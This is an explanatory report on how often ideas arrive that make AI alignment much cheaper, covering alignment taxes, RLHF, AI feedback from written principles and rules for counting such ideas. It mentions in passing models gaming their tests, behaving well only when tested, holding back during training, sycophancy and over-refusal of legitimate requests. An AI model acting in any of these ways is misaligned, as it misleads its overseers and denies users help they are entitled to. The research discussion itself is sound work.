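# How often do ideas arrive that make AI alignment much cheaper? Estimating a rate from ten years of examples

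## What is being estimated, and why anyone wants the number

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Most of that work now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. These are mainly large language models, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first train to predict text and then train further to behave well. The further training can go wrong in ways that are hard to see from outside. A model may learn to exploit a flaw in the test that scores it, or to behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

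Supporters claim that a small number of ideas made alignment much cheaper between 2016 and 2025. The best-known example is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers use the comparisons to steer it, so they don't have to write down a rule for good behaviour. A cost-changing idea is one that cuts the cost of a given level of alignment by a large factor, or makes a previously unaffordable level affordable. This report estimates how often such ideas arrive.

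### What safety costs

Safety work costs money because people still do so much of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the alignment training of commercial models relies heavily on people, who review what a model does, change the training and review it again. Each round takes time, during which a competitor may release its own system. It also takes computing power that the company could have put into a more capable model, as does any monitoring after release, for instance by another model that reads the output. Researchers call the extra money, time and computing power the alignment tax.

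How much of this work is enough depends on what a developer has to show before using the system. One way to set the requirement is to ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Jacob Pfau, 2025) works through an example from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its main claim is that a model is safe to use over some range of problems, and this is broken down into the claims that must hold for it to be true. The example uses debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The safety case needs a theoretical result that the debaters are honest at equilibrium, and test evidence that training reached that equilibrium. It also needs grounds for believing that the model did not hold back during training by avoiding behaviour that training would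 have reinforced, a problem known as exploration hacking.

Parts of that argument are still missing. Pfau thinks existing methods cannot adequately supervise a model on tasks that have no human-labelled answers. A cost-changing idea might supply one of the missing parts, or provide the evidence for a claim using far fewer resources.

### Many small improvements, or one missing idea

How useful it is to know the rate depends on how safety improves. Boilers and aircraft became safe through many improvements to valves, materials, inspections and procedures, and no single step accounts for the result. If alignment improves the same way, a planner can budget for it much as for other engineering, and an idea that makes it much cheaper is a bonus. Other problems see little progress for decades until someone has the right idea. If alignment is like that, more money for existing methods helps little,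 and a forecast depends almost entirely on the rate of new ideas.

Roger Dearnaley (2026), in *How hard a problem is alignment*, tried to put numbers on the difference. He started from a diagram by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which marks the possible difficulty of alignment as trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, or impossible. (P versus NP is the open mathematical problem of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) Dearnaley had a language model roughly estimate the labour behind the three middle marks, counting only safety work for steam engines but all the rocketry that led up to Apollo.

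| Task | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000, some two-thirds of it boiler inspection |
| Rocketry to the end of Apollo | 1903 to 1972 | 3.3 to 3.7 million |
| P versus NP | 1971 to the present, unsolved | 3,000 to 6,000 so far; perhaps 6,000 to 60,000 in all |

Dearnaley concludes that past the Apollo mark, the scale measures how much a problem depends on a shift in thinking that money does not readily buy. The amount of work needed does not explain the order of the marks. P versus NP may need about as much labour as making boilers safe did, but it sits beyond Apollo because very few people can do useful work on it and a government could not speed it up much by hiring.

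He thinks alignment is probably more work than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo. He compared how far those two fields had come after about as much effort as alignment has had, which he puts very loosely at 10,000 person-years. Boiler safety reached that point in the 1880s, when it was close to done. Rocketry reached it around 1950, when engineers were still working from captured German V-2s and a Moon landing looked decades away at best. Alignment seems to him to lie in between, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent finished. He calls that percentage a gut feeling, and language models produced the person-year figures, so the placement is essentially one informed person's opinion.

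Dearnaley argues that alignment is much more plausibly as hard as P versus NP if most current work will not carry over to systems far more capable than people, and if success requires an abstract advance that few or no researchers are pursuing. He doubts both claims. Safety in most fields has come from layering precautions, and he expects AI to resemble aviation or nuclear power more than cryptography.

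In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) wants ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to intent, and he expects to find them through repeated experiments. He does not believe that one clever idea would be enough. The gradual picture depends on developers being able to try repeatedly. In early 2026 Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quoted Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who had left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no new model leaps so far ahead of the rest that a single failure would be final.

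Opponents of this view dispute its assumption that people will get second chances. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* recalls the steam vehicle that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769 without brakes and allegedly crashed into a wall. Later builders could add brakes. A similar oversight in a system much more intelligent than any human might leave nobody able to correct it. One reader answered that Olah's scale measures total effort, regardless of how people apply it. If so, a problem could take no more work than the steam engine did and still need to be solved in advance.

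Richard Ngo uses the history of science to argue that alignment research is missing ideas. In *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, he says that breakthroughs like Einstein's or Darwin's rest on an insight that a listener can recognise as important before accepting it as true. He considers eight candidate insights, most of them from alignment research. One is to split a complex task so that humans can supervise the parts, and another is to leave an AI system uncertain about what people want, so that it accepts correction. Ngo finds none of them strong enough for the hard version of the problem, in which a method must keep working however capable the system becomes, because the optimisation that produces general intelligence also pushes towards misalignment by default. In his view, loosely directed tinkering therefore tends to make a proposal's flaws harder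 to spot without removing them.

Ngo accepts that alignment may turn out to be an engineering problem. But according to Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, thinks no plausible amount of ordinary engineering will prevent catastrophe without major new insights.

Such an insight can be simple and still take a long time to find. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) give an example from neural networks in *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each unit of a network applies a small formula to its input. Early designers chose the sigmoid, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network using quantities called gradients, and the sigmoid tends to shrink them until learning stalls. Replacing negative inputs with zero and leaving the others alone is simpler and works much better, but researchers took decades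 to adopt it.

Hubinger also expects alignment to get harder. He argues that the failures so far were the easy kind, because people could read what the model had done and recognise the fault. Nobody has yet had to oversee a system smarter than its overseers. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, likewise told Transformer that the field is still working on "easy mode". But Hubinger's views only partly support the claim that a single idea is missing. He thinks Apollo-level difficulty remains quite possible and is "somewhat skeptical" of P versus NP, though he grants that the truth could come close to it. He also proposes nine lines of research, which looks more like a large programme than a search for one idea.

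The remaining safety gap gives some support to doubts that small steps will be enough. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, said in December 2025 that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks that people accept from things like nuclear reactors. Even if incremental work halved the risk every year, which would be fast, a millionfold reduction would take twenty years. But Russell drew a conclusion about regulation, and the gap could be due to too little effort as well as too few ideas.

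The two pictures overlap in practice. Steam-engine safety needed thermodynamics, a new branch of physics, and Dearnaley concedes that alignment may also need a body of theory that does not yet exist. Conversely, Adam Shimi, commenting on Ngo's essay, argued that great insights usually grow out of earlier steps that looked clumsy or wrong at the time. So a field can advance by steady work and also have a few ideas that changed how much work was needed, in which case it makes sense to count those ideas.

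### The arrival rate

The arrival rate is the expected number of ideas that make alignment much cheaper, per year or per unit of research effort. The simplest estimate is the number of ideas divided by the number of years. If a strict rule for what counts admits 2 ideas in the ten years from 2016 to 2025, the rate is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average. A middle rule that admits 4 ideas gives 0.4 a year, and a lenient rule that admits 8 gives 0.8. At these rates, we would expect 1, 2 or 4 more ideas over the next five years.

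The difference matters to anyone who must commit money before the ideas exist. A safety plan that needs two new ideas within five years is unlikely to get them at a rate of 0.2 a year, but likely to at 0.8. Larger decisions depend on the same uncertainty. Dearnaley argues that clear evidence that alignment is an Apollo-sized problem would justify a dramatic increase in funding (Apollo cost roughly $200 billion in today's money), whereas clear evidence that it is a problem like P versus NP would justify an enforced pause in AI development. A rate estimated from ten years of history cannot settle which kind of problem alignment is, but it can show how much a plan assumes about future ideas.

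An average alone does not reveal how far it might mislead, and for that one needs a model of how the ideas arrive. The usual model for rare events is the Poisson process, which makes three assumptions:

- The rate is constant, so 2017 was as likely to produce an idea as 2024.
- Events are independent, so an idea this year makes another next year neither more nor less likely.
- No two events happen at the same instant, so one can count them singly.

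Under these assumptions, a long gap since the last idea does not make the next one more likely to arrive soon, which people often find odd. At a rate of 0.2 ideas a year, the expected wait from today is five years, whether the last idea came yesterday or a decade ago, though the next could still arrive within a month.

The Poisson process fits alignment research badly in some ways. The field has grown, which should raise the rate unless ideas are getting harder to find. Ideas also build on one another. For example, researchers who had trained models on human judgements later let a model do part of the judging. Two groups may also publish nearly the same idea within weeks, which makes it unclear whether to count one event or two. The Poisson process is still a sensible starting point because it has only one unknown parameter, and two to eight events are hardly enough to estimate more.

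Nobody appears to have published an arrival rate for alignment ideas. The closest work concerns AI itself. In 2018 the Median Group, a research organisation, compiled a timeline of the insights behind current AI, reaching back to Han-dynasty China. *More Insight Timelines* describes this work and proposes a similar timeline for alignment, with insights weighted by importance, to help forecast progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, includes an insights-based model and Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors in its comparison of forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that Davidson's method assumes almost no knowledge of how AI works inside.

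The closest figure for alignment is in a risk table on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, which gives "alignment breakthroughs" a likelihood of 20 per cent for 2025–2027. If that means the chance of at least one breakthrough in three years, the equivalent Poisson rate is about 0.07 a year, or one every thirteen years. This is roughly a third of the rate from the strict count. The two numbers do not conflict, because the table's figure is a forecast for one short period, and a "breakthrough" may well be rarer than a cost-changing idea.

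Getting from a simple division to a usable number takes several steps, and an error in an early step carries through to the rest. The first step is to define what counts as a cost-changing idea. The next is to list the candidates from 2016 to 2025, with evidence of what each one saved. The list then needs correcting for hindsight and for the tendency to remember successes. The corrected count can be turned into a rate, with a range wide enough to reflect how few events there are. The next steps are to choose whether to divide by calendar years or research effort, and then to compare the result with the histories of other fields, which can supply a starting estimate where the alignment record is too thin. The last step is to apply the range to decisions about safety spending.

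## What counts as an idea that changed the cost

Two people who review the same ten years of research should arrive at the same count. The word "breakthrough" is too loose for this. In October 2023 a new weekly newsletter, *AI Alignment Breakthroughs this Week*, used it for any significant discovery that advances the state of the art, and its writer therefore expected to find several every week. One reader doubted that alignment had ever had a breakthrough, which this reader thought had to solve a longstanding problem or open a promising direction that nobody expected. The reader considered the newsletter's items just results. *Question 5*, an essay on forecasting advanced AI, uses an even stricter standard. Its examples of major breakthroughs are changes to the whole of machine learning, such as deep learning and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

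A definition based on cost is easier to apply, because people can measure costs, at least in principle. But they first have to agree on which costs to include, what to compare them with and how large the saving must be.

### Three kinds of cost

Jan Leike, who was then at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability. The aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one.
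- A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate answers.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a model that predicts text and having one that is aligned enough to release.

Researchers usually measure the performance tax as a drop in test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

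$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, and the two θs are the model before and after safety training.

It is not obvious how to express a drop of three points on a test as a tax. Leike therefore asks how much extra computing power the aligned model needs, when it answers, to get back to the original performance. One way to use that power is to generate several answers and keep the best. If the model always has to generate two, it uses twice the computing power, which is a 100 per cent tax. Leike also considers a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, and puts the tax at 40 per cent. That figure counts all four answers, but only three are extra. Counting only the extra answers, as in the first example, gives a tax of 30 per cent.

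The time tax can fall without a new idea. Leike says his team took about nine months to align GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and could later produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing code and data. This threefold reduction came from accumulated engineering, so it does not count here.

Test scores also don't measure how hard a method is to implement. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts implementation complexity as part of the alignment tax, along with lost capability. Its proposed method adds synthetic text to a developer's existing training data, so it requires no new algorithm. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, finds that studies of the alignment tax measure different parts of the trade-off. It recommends measuring safety, fit with people's preferences and usefulness together.

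Two of Leike's taxes can be added together in money. If D is the development cost, t is the performance tax as a fraction of running costs, and U is the cost of running the model over its lifetime, the total is D + tU. Suppose a filter costs $1 million to develop and adds 10 per cent to running costs, while retraining the model costs $5 million and adds nothing. If the model costs $100 million to run over its lifetime, the filter costs $11 million in total, 2.2 times as much as retraining. If the model costs only $10 million to run, the filter costs $2 million and is cheaper than retraining. Whether an idea saves money therefore depends on how much people use the model, and the counts here refer to leading models in wide use. Delay is harder to price because its cost depends on what competitors are doing, so it is best recorded separately in months.

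The saving factor measures only the reduction in the tax. A method that cuts the tax from 10 per cent to 1 per cent therefore counts as a tenfold saving, although it lowers the total cost of the model by only about 8 per cent. That reduction can still determine whether a company uses the method. Leike thinks even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch.

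He is much less concerned about the tax on AI systems that do alignment research, since they do not have to win customers. If the research would cost 1 per cent as much as developing the next model, a 1,000 per cent tax would raise that to only 11 per cent. A tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable for these systems.

### What InstructGPT cost

InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, shows how much the apparent cost of one method can vary. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked model-written answers. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples. It then trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to steer GPT-3 towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Training on human preferences in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback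 (RLHF).

The figures for computing used come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which gives them in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second.

| Cost | Petaflop/s-days | Share of the cost of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% of training compute |
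| Training on example answers | 4.9 | 0.1% of training compute |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% of training compute |
| All development of InstructGPT (Leike's guess) | not given | 5 to 20% of development cost |

Alignment added less than 2 per cent to the computing power used. Leike's guess, which he calls "pretty rough", is three to twelve times as high because it is a share of all development costs, including staff, software and contractors, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Outsiders cannot check the guess because Ouyang and colleagues did not disclose their total computing use or what they paid the contractors. Leike adds that most of the development cost does not depend on model size, so the same work would be a smaller share of a larger model's cost.

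The benefit was large. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This hundredfold difference in size overstates the saving, because the original GPT-3 was not the best alternative. At equal size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time to GPT-3, and 71 per cent of the time to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt. Training on example answers alone worked better than prompting. A fair estimate of the saving compares a new method with the cheapest known method that reaches the same level, which here might be careful prompting or training on more examples.

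### Methods that seem to pay for themselves

Some alignment methods appear to have a negative tax, because they make a model more capable as well as better behaved. *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives RLHF as its main example. The major developers all adopted it, including some that seem to care little about alignment, because it made their models more useful. The essay quotes a 2022 Anthropic finding that this kind of training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

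The tax can be positive on one test and negative on another. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original kind of training. The improved model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, but still did worse on translation and two reading comprehension tests. Leike thinks the tax on usability was clearly negative, since most customers preferred InstructGPT. He notes that this leaves out any tax from content restrictions, such as refusals of legitimate requests.

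Definitions of the tax also differ. The formula above gives a negative tax when the score rises, whereas *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, counts this as no tax. One commenter on the essay argued that the tax can't fall below zero, because the model would probably have become even more capable if the raters had rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm. Another commenter said the tax is positive whenever a company could have bought more capability by spending the same money elsewhere.

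A more serious objection is that RLHF hides the faults it doesn't fix. Raters can only reward what they can see, so a model may learn to look good where it is not. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* argues that RLHF conceals problems that alignment researchers would otherwise work on, and that it speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems by making AI more useful. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) says that training for raters' approval causes sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and is partly responsible for made-up facts. In a mild case, InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with one clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility about what the model knew.

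The defenders of the idea of a negative alignment tax agreed in the comments that RLHF is far from perfect and will not scale to much more capable systems. But they thought it plainly false that today's models would be better aligned without it, since a model without RLHF might tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax.

People who disagree about whether RLHF made alignment cheaper are mostly talking about different things. RLHF made it much cheaper to get good behaviour that people can check, but nobody has shown that it made hidden faults cheaper to find or remove. The count therefore credits an idea only with a level of alignment that somebody has tested. It also leaves commercial gains out of the cost, because otherwise a method that paid for itself would have a cost of zero or less, and dividing by that would give no meaningful saving factor.

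*RLHF is the worst possible thing* would reject this compromise, because it measures progress by the effect on society as a whole. In its example, a developer can use RLHF to train an AI moderator that removes spambots or to train better spambots, and the spambots are easier to train. By that standard, RLHF could count as a step backwards. But the standard is of little use for counting ideas, because people would rarely agree on how much of what happens to a society is due to one training method.

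### Three counting rules

Each rule has a test of how widely developers use the idea and a test of how much it saves.

| Rule | Use | Saving | Working count, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Standard practice at several leading developers | At least tenfold, or a level of alignment newly affordable | 2 |
| Middle | Used in at least one deployed leading model | At least twofold, or a level newly affordable | 4 |
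| Lenient | Published, with later research that builds on it or tests it | A published claim to meet the middle rule's saving test | 8 |

"Several" means three or more. The counts are nested, so the 8 ideas include the 4, and the 4 include the 2. The only exception would be an idea that a company used but never published, which could pass the middle rule but fail the lenient one.

An idea makes a level of alignment newly affordable if no developer could previously have reached that level on a realistic budget. Its saving factor cannot be calculated, because there is no earlier price to compare. InstructGPT may again be an example. Ouyang and colleagues note that having people supervise a model on every task would be prohibitively expensive, yet InstructGPT could follow some instructions in other languages although more than 96 per cent of its training data was in English. To keep ideas from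 qualifying too easily in this way, anyone counting ideas should require a demonstration that the new method reaches the level and evidence that earlier methods did not.

Wide use is good evidence that a method works outside the laboratory at a cost companies will bear. It is weaker evidence that the method made alignment cheaper, because companies also adopt methods that help sell products. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* argues that RLHF's contribution to capabilities has become more prominent than its contribution to safety. The strict and middle rules therefore require evidence of a saving as well as use. They may still miss a method that greatly improves safety but gives companies no commercial reason to adopt it.

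The lenient rule avoids that problem by relying on published claims, but these can be hard to verify. *The case for a negative alignment tax* cites OpenAI's o1 as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both capability and safety. A commenter replied that OpenAI's public documents don't show whether it trained o1 this way. So even if o1 did improve on both, that would be weak evidence for rewarding each step.

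### How high to set the bar

The newsletter's ratings show how sharply the count falls as the threshold rises. After the argument over its name, the writer began rating items from one to five in *AI Alignment [Incremental Progress Units] this week (10/08/23)* (2023). A one is progress with known techniques that an expert could have predicted. A five solves a problem that people had considered a major obstacle on at least one path to alignment. Two weeks later, *AI Alignment Incremental Progress Units this week (10/22/23)* (2023) rated 27 items. 18 scored at least two, 10 at least three, 3 at least four, and none five. Two of the three that scored four were about generating images, a topic the writer had included for fun. At that weekly pace, counting every item would give about 14,000 breakthroughs in ten years.

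Savings may follow a similar pattern, with many small ones and few large ones. A common model is a power law, in which the number of ideas that save at least a factor of *s* is proportional to 1/*s*^α. Raising the threshold from a twofold to a tenfold saving then divides the count by 2.2 if α is 0.5, by 5 if α is 1, and by 25 if α is 2. Nobody seems to have measured α for alignment ideas.

The working counts fall more slowly than they would with an exponent of 1. The count halves from 4 under the middle rule to 2 under the strict rule, even though the strict rule also requires wider use. This could be because ideas that make something practical for the first time pass at either threshold. The exponent could also be lower than 1, but there are too few ideas to conclude much from the difference.

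Measurement error matters most for ideas near a threshold. Leike worked on InstructGPT, and his estimate of its development cost still spans a factor of four. With that much uncertainty, someone counting ideas often cannot tell whether an idea cut the cost by a factor of 1.5 or 3, and so cannot be sure whether it passes the middle rule. A tenfold threshold is safer because fewer ideas are likely to fall near it.

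A fixed threshold can also give a false picture of the trend. A commenter on *Question 5* imagined a field in which each discovery is half as important as the one before, while the gaps between discoveries keep shrinking. The discoveries arrive in years 1, 1.5, 1.83, 2.08 and 2.28, and their sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. If the threshold is 1/16, breakthroughs seem to be speeding up. But the next discovery, in year 2.45, is too small to count, and so are all later ones. The commenter worried that somebody would then lower the threshold to 1/32 and announce that progress was still accelerating. The best protection against this is to fix the threshold before looking at the list.

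### One idea or several

Training on human preferences could be counted as one idea or three, because it developed in steps. According to Ouyang and colleagues, researchers first developed it in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. In 2019 and 2020 others used it to improve language models' summaries, and InstructGPT then extended it to almost any kind of instruction.

The steps contain smaller ideas too. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had each contractor rank between four and nine answers to the same question. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons and is far quicker than judging 36 pairs separately. Even so, ranking probably does not deserve its own place on the list.

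Splitting one idea into several can raise or lower the count. Suppose that three successive steps each cut the cost by a factor of 2.2, for a combined factor of about 10.6. Counted as one idea, they add one to both the strict count and the middle count. Counted separately, they add three to the middle count and none to the strict count, assuming that developers use them widely enough.

We can compare each step with the cheapest method available just before it, which may be an earlier step in the same line of work. If a step passes the saving test on its own, it counts as a new idea. Otherwise, we merge it with the idea it improves and add its savings to that idea's total. A method that two groups publish independently counts once.

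### Dates, and savings that shrink

We could date an idea from when somebody first stated it, first showed that it worked, or first put it into routine use. For training on preferences, every reasonable choice falls between 2017 and 2022, well inside the ten-year window. For an idea near the edge of the window, the choice can decide whether it is included. For example, a method that researchers published in 2014 and developers adopted in 2018 is included only if we date it from adoption.

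The choice of date also affects the rate if the field is growing. Suppose the number of new ideas rises by 20 per cent a year and each takes four years to reach routine use. Over the same ten years, only about half as many ideas would be adopted as first stated, because the adopted ideas were stated four years earlier, when the field was smaller.

An idea's date in this report is the date of its first statement, meaning the first publication that describes the method clearly enough for others to try it on an AI system. The definition requires that much detail because most ideas have older roots. People have trained animals with rewards for thousands of years, but nobody could have built InstructGPT from that. A planner who needs to know when an idea will be usable has to add the adoption lag, the time from first statement to routine use in leading systems.

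Some savings do not last. Leike expects current methods to eventually fail on more capable models, particularly once those models do work that people struggle to judge. Today's cheap training would then no longer achieve the same level of alignment, and developers would need new methods, perhaps ones in which AI systems help people evaluate the work. The Anthropic finding shows that costs can also fall as models grow, since small models had an alignment tax that large ones did not.

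Because the rate measures how often ideas arrive, an idea that passed the test on the leading models of its day stays on the list even if its saving later shrinks. It comes off the list if later evidence shows that the saving was never real, for example because the method only taught models to hide a fault it seemed to remove.

For planning, how long a saving lasts matters as much as how often new ones arrive, because the average number in effect is the arrival rate multiplied by how long each lasts. At the middle rate of 0.4 ideas a year, developers can expect to have about two savings in effect at any time if each lasts five years, and eventually eight if each lasts twenty.

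## The candidates from 2016 to 2025, with their costs

Eight ideas pass at least the lenient rule, but only three have published cost figures: learning from human preferences, AI feedback guided by written principles, and safeguard classifiers. For the other five, we have to infer the saving or accept someone's claim.

### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In an Atari game the score can serve as the reward, but scrambling an egg has no built-in score, and a formula written by hand tends to miss part of what people want. A person could reward the system directly, but would then have to supervise all of its practice, which can take thousands of hours.

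Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this with a reward model, like the one that OpenAI later trained for InstructGPT. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model assumes that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

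where R is the total predicted reward over a clip. Two clips with equal totals have a 50 per cent chance each. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 to 88 per cent.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, the method nearly matched systems trained on the true reward, using 700 comparisons per task. With 5,500 comparisons, it did well on some Atari games but never got past the first level of Q\*bert. It would be hard to write a reward for doing a backflip, but a simulated robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

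People have to keep giving feedback as the system learns. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the system did. Christiano and colleagues estimate that the reward model cut the human input by a factor of roughly 1,000. Training on one Atari game took about five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, plus $25 of computing. Without the reward model, the labour would have cost roughly $36,000.

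That comparison overstates the savings, because nobody would have paid $36,000 to train a system to play one Atari game. The realistic alternatives were earlier forms of preference learning. Researchers had tried the same basic approach in 2012 and 2014, but only on small problems, and they had to choose by hand which features of the behaviour could affect the reward. The 2017 method handled robots with dozens of moving parts and needed no hand-chosen features. It therefore passes the strict rule by making a new level of alignment affordable, regardless of exactly how much it cut costs.

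The idea's age is less clear. Paul Christiano, the lead researcher, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he first wrote about the topic in 2015. This report dates the idea to 2017, when a version that others could run on deep networks appeared. Dating it to the 2012 work or the 2015 post would put it outside the window.

The method came into routine use with InstructGPT in 2022, five years later. Christiano explains some of the delay in his retrospective. A mid-2017 prototype with language models did not look good enough to scale up. He had planned to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, but the team did not complete its first such project until 2019. A later project made the method ready for products.

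A 2026 statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still treats the method as the starting point for newer ones, presenting AI feedback and training on checkable results, such as the answer to a sum, as extensions of it. But collecting human preferences has become expensive again. A textbook with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts the 2026 price of one human preference at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. The Atari comparisons cost less than one cent each because choosing between two short clips takes a few seconds. Judging two long answers takes much longer and often needs an expert.

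### Would it have come anyway?

Christiano says in the comments on his retrospective that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He says that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in the harder problems that would follow. The early work let people start on those problems sooner. As language models improved, the need for something like RLHF became more obvious and the work became easier. Christiano expects that even without the early work, John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good.

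A commenter disagreed, arguing that if RLHF had been bound to arrive, someone unconnected with the original team would probably have built their own system by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to the commenter, the only other company focused on making AI more capable that had one by then was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

The two also disagreed about how good the alternatives were. Christiano thinks imitation learning, in which a model trains on examples of good answers, works nearly as well. The commenter pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft put into Bing in early 2023, and called it economically unviable because it behaved so badly. An outside observer had guessed Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Another participant replied that Sydney had faults, such as constant repetition, that other models trained without RLHF did not have, so Microsoft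 may simply have trained it poorly.

Two OpenAI models offer a somewhat better test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with imitation learning on the answers human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano saw only modest differences between them. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed other things too. One commenter also found ChatGPT, the successor to text-davinci-003, much better at conversation.

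An idea that would have come anyway still counts as an arrival. The argument about alternatives matters more because it affects the size of the saving. If imitation works nearly as well for language models, the reward model and reinforcement learning may save much less than tenfold there. However, text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings of a model's own answers. The broad idea of letting people judge behaviour instead of specifying it covers both models and still qualifies under the strict rule.

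Christiano also admits that he had expected more advanced methods, such as debate, to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he was wrong about the necessary size by a factor of about 100. An idea can therefore come years before models are good enough for it to save anything.

### AI feedback guided by written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a model guided by 16 written principles to judge which answers were harmful. Under one principle, the model picks the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Anthropic had previously paid crowdworkers to compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harm. The new method kept human judgements only for helpfulness.

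The training has two stages. In the first, a helpful model answers a harmful request, then criticises and rewrites its answer several times, each time using a randomly chosen principle. A fresh model then learns to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this new model writes pairs of answers, and another model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The rest works like RLHF, using 182,831 AI comparisons for harm and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

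Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. Its responses also included reasons for its objections, while the older model's responses on sensitive subjects were often just refusals. With too much training, the new model's responses became preachy, and some replies to hostile questions included assurances that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for".

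Bai and colleagues give no price for their labels, but Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) give one for theirs in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study. They asked a language model which of two summaries was better, using instructions much like those that human raters receive. The model judged each pair twice, once in each order, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. At GPT-4's prices, this came to about $0.06 per pair. A commercial labelling service would have charged about $0.67, eleven times as much. The estimate leaves out the cost of training human raters, hiring experts, and setting up the AI labelling.

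The cheaper AI labels were about as good for training as human labels. When people compared summaries from models trained on each, they preferred each model's half the time. For harmless dialogue, raters judged 88 per cent of answers harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, against 76 per cent with human feedback and 64 per cent with neither. The reward models trained on AI labels were nevertheless worse at predicting human choices.

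The saving on the whole labelling bill depends on how many human labels remain. Suppose each of Bai and colleagues' AI comparisons replaced one human comparison. At the prices from Lee and colleagues, human labels alone would have cost about $213,000, and the mix of human and AI labels about $102,000. That saving is only twofold, and even free AI labels could not have raised it above 2.4, because people still made all the helpfulness judgements. But Lee and colleagues replaced human judgements of helpfulness too, and people liked the results equally well. So a tenfold saving on labels is realistic, and the idea passes the strict rule's saving test. AI labels also save time, because a developer who changes a principle can generate new labels without hiring anyone, but nobody has measured this saving in months.

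There is less evidence of wide use than for RLHF, because companies disclose little about their training. Anthropic has used the method for its Claude models since 2023. The Chinese developer DeepSeek described using a constitutional approach in its V3 technical report of December 2024, and OpenAI uses models to grade answers against its written safety rules. The strict rule requires use by three leading developers, so the method just meets it.

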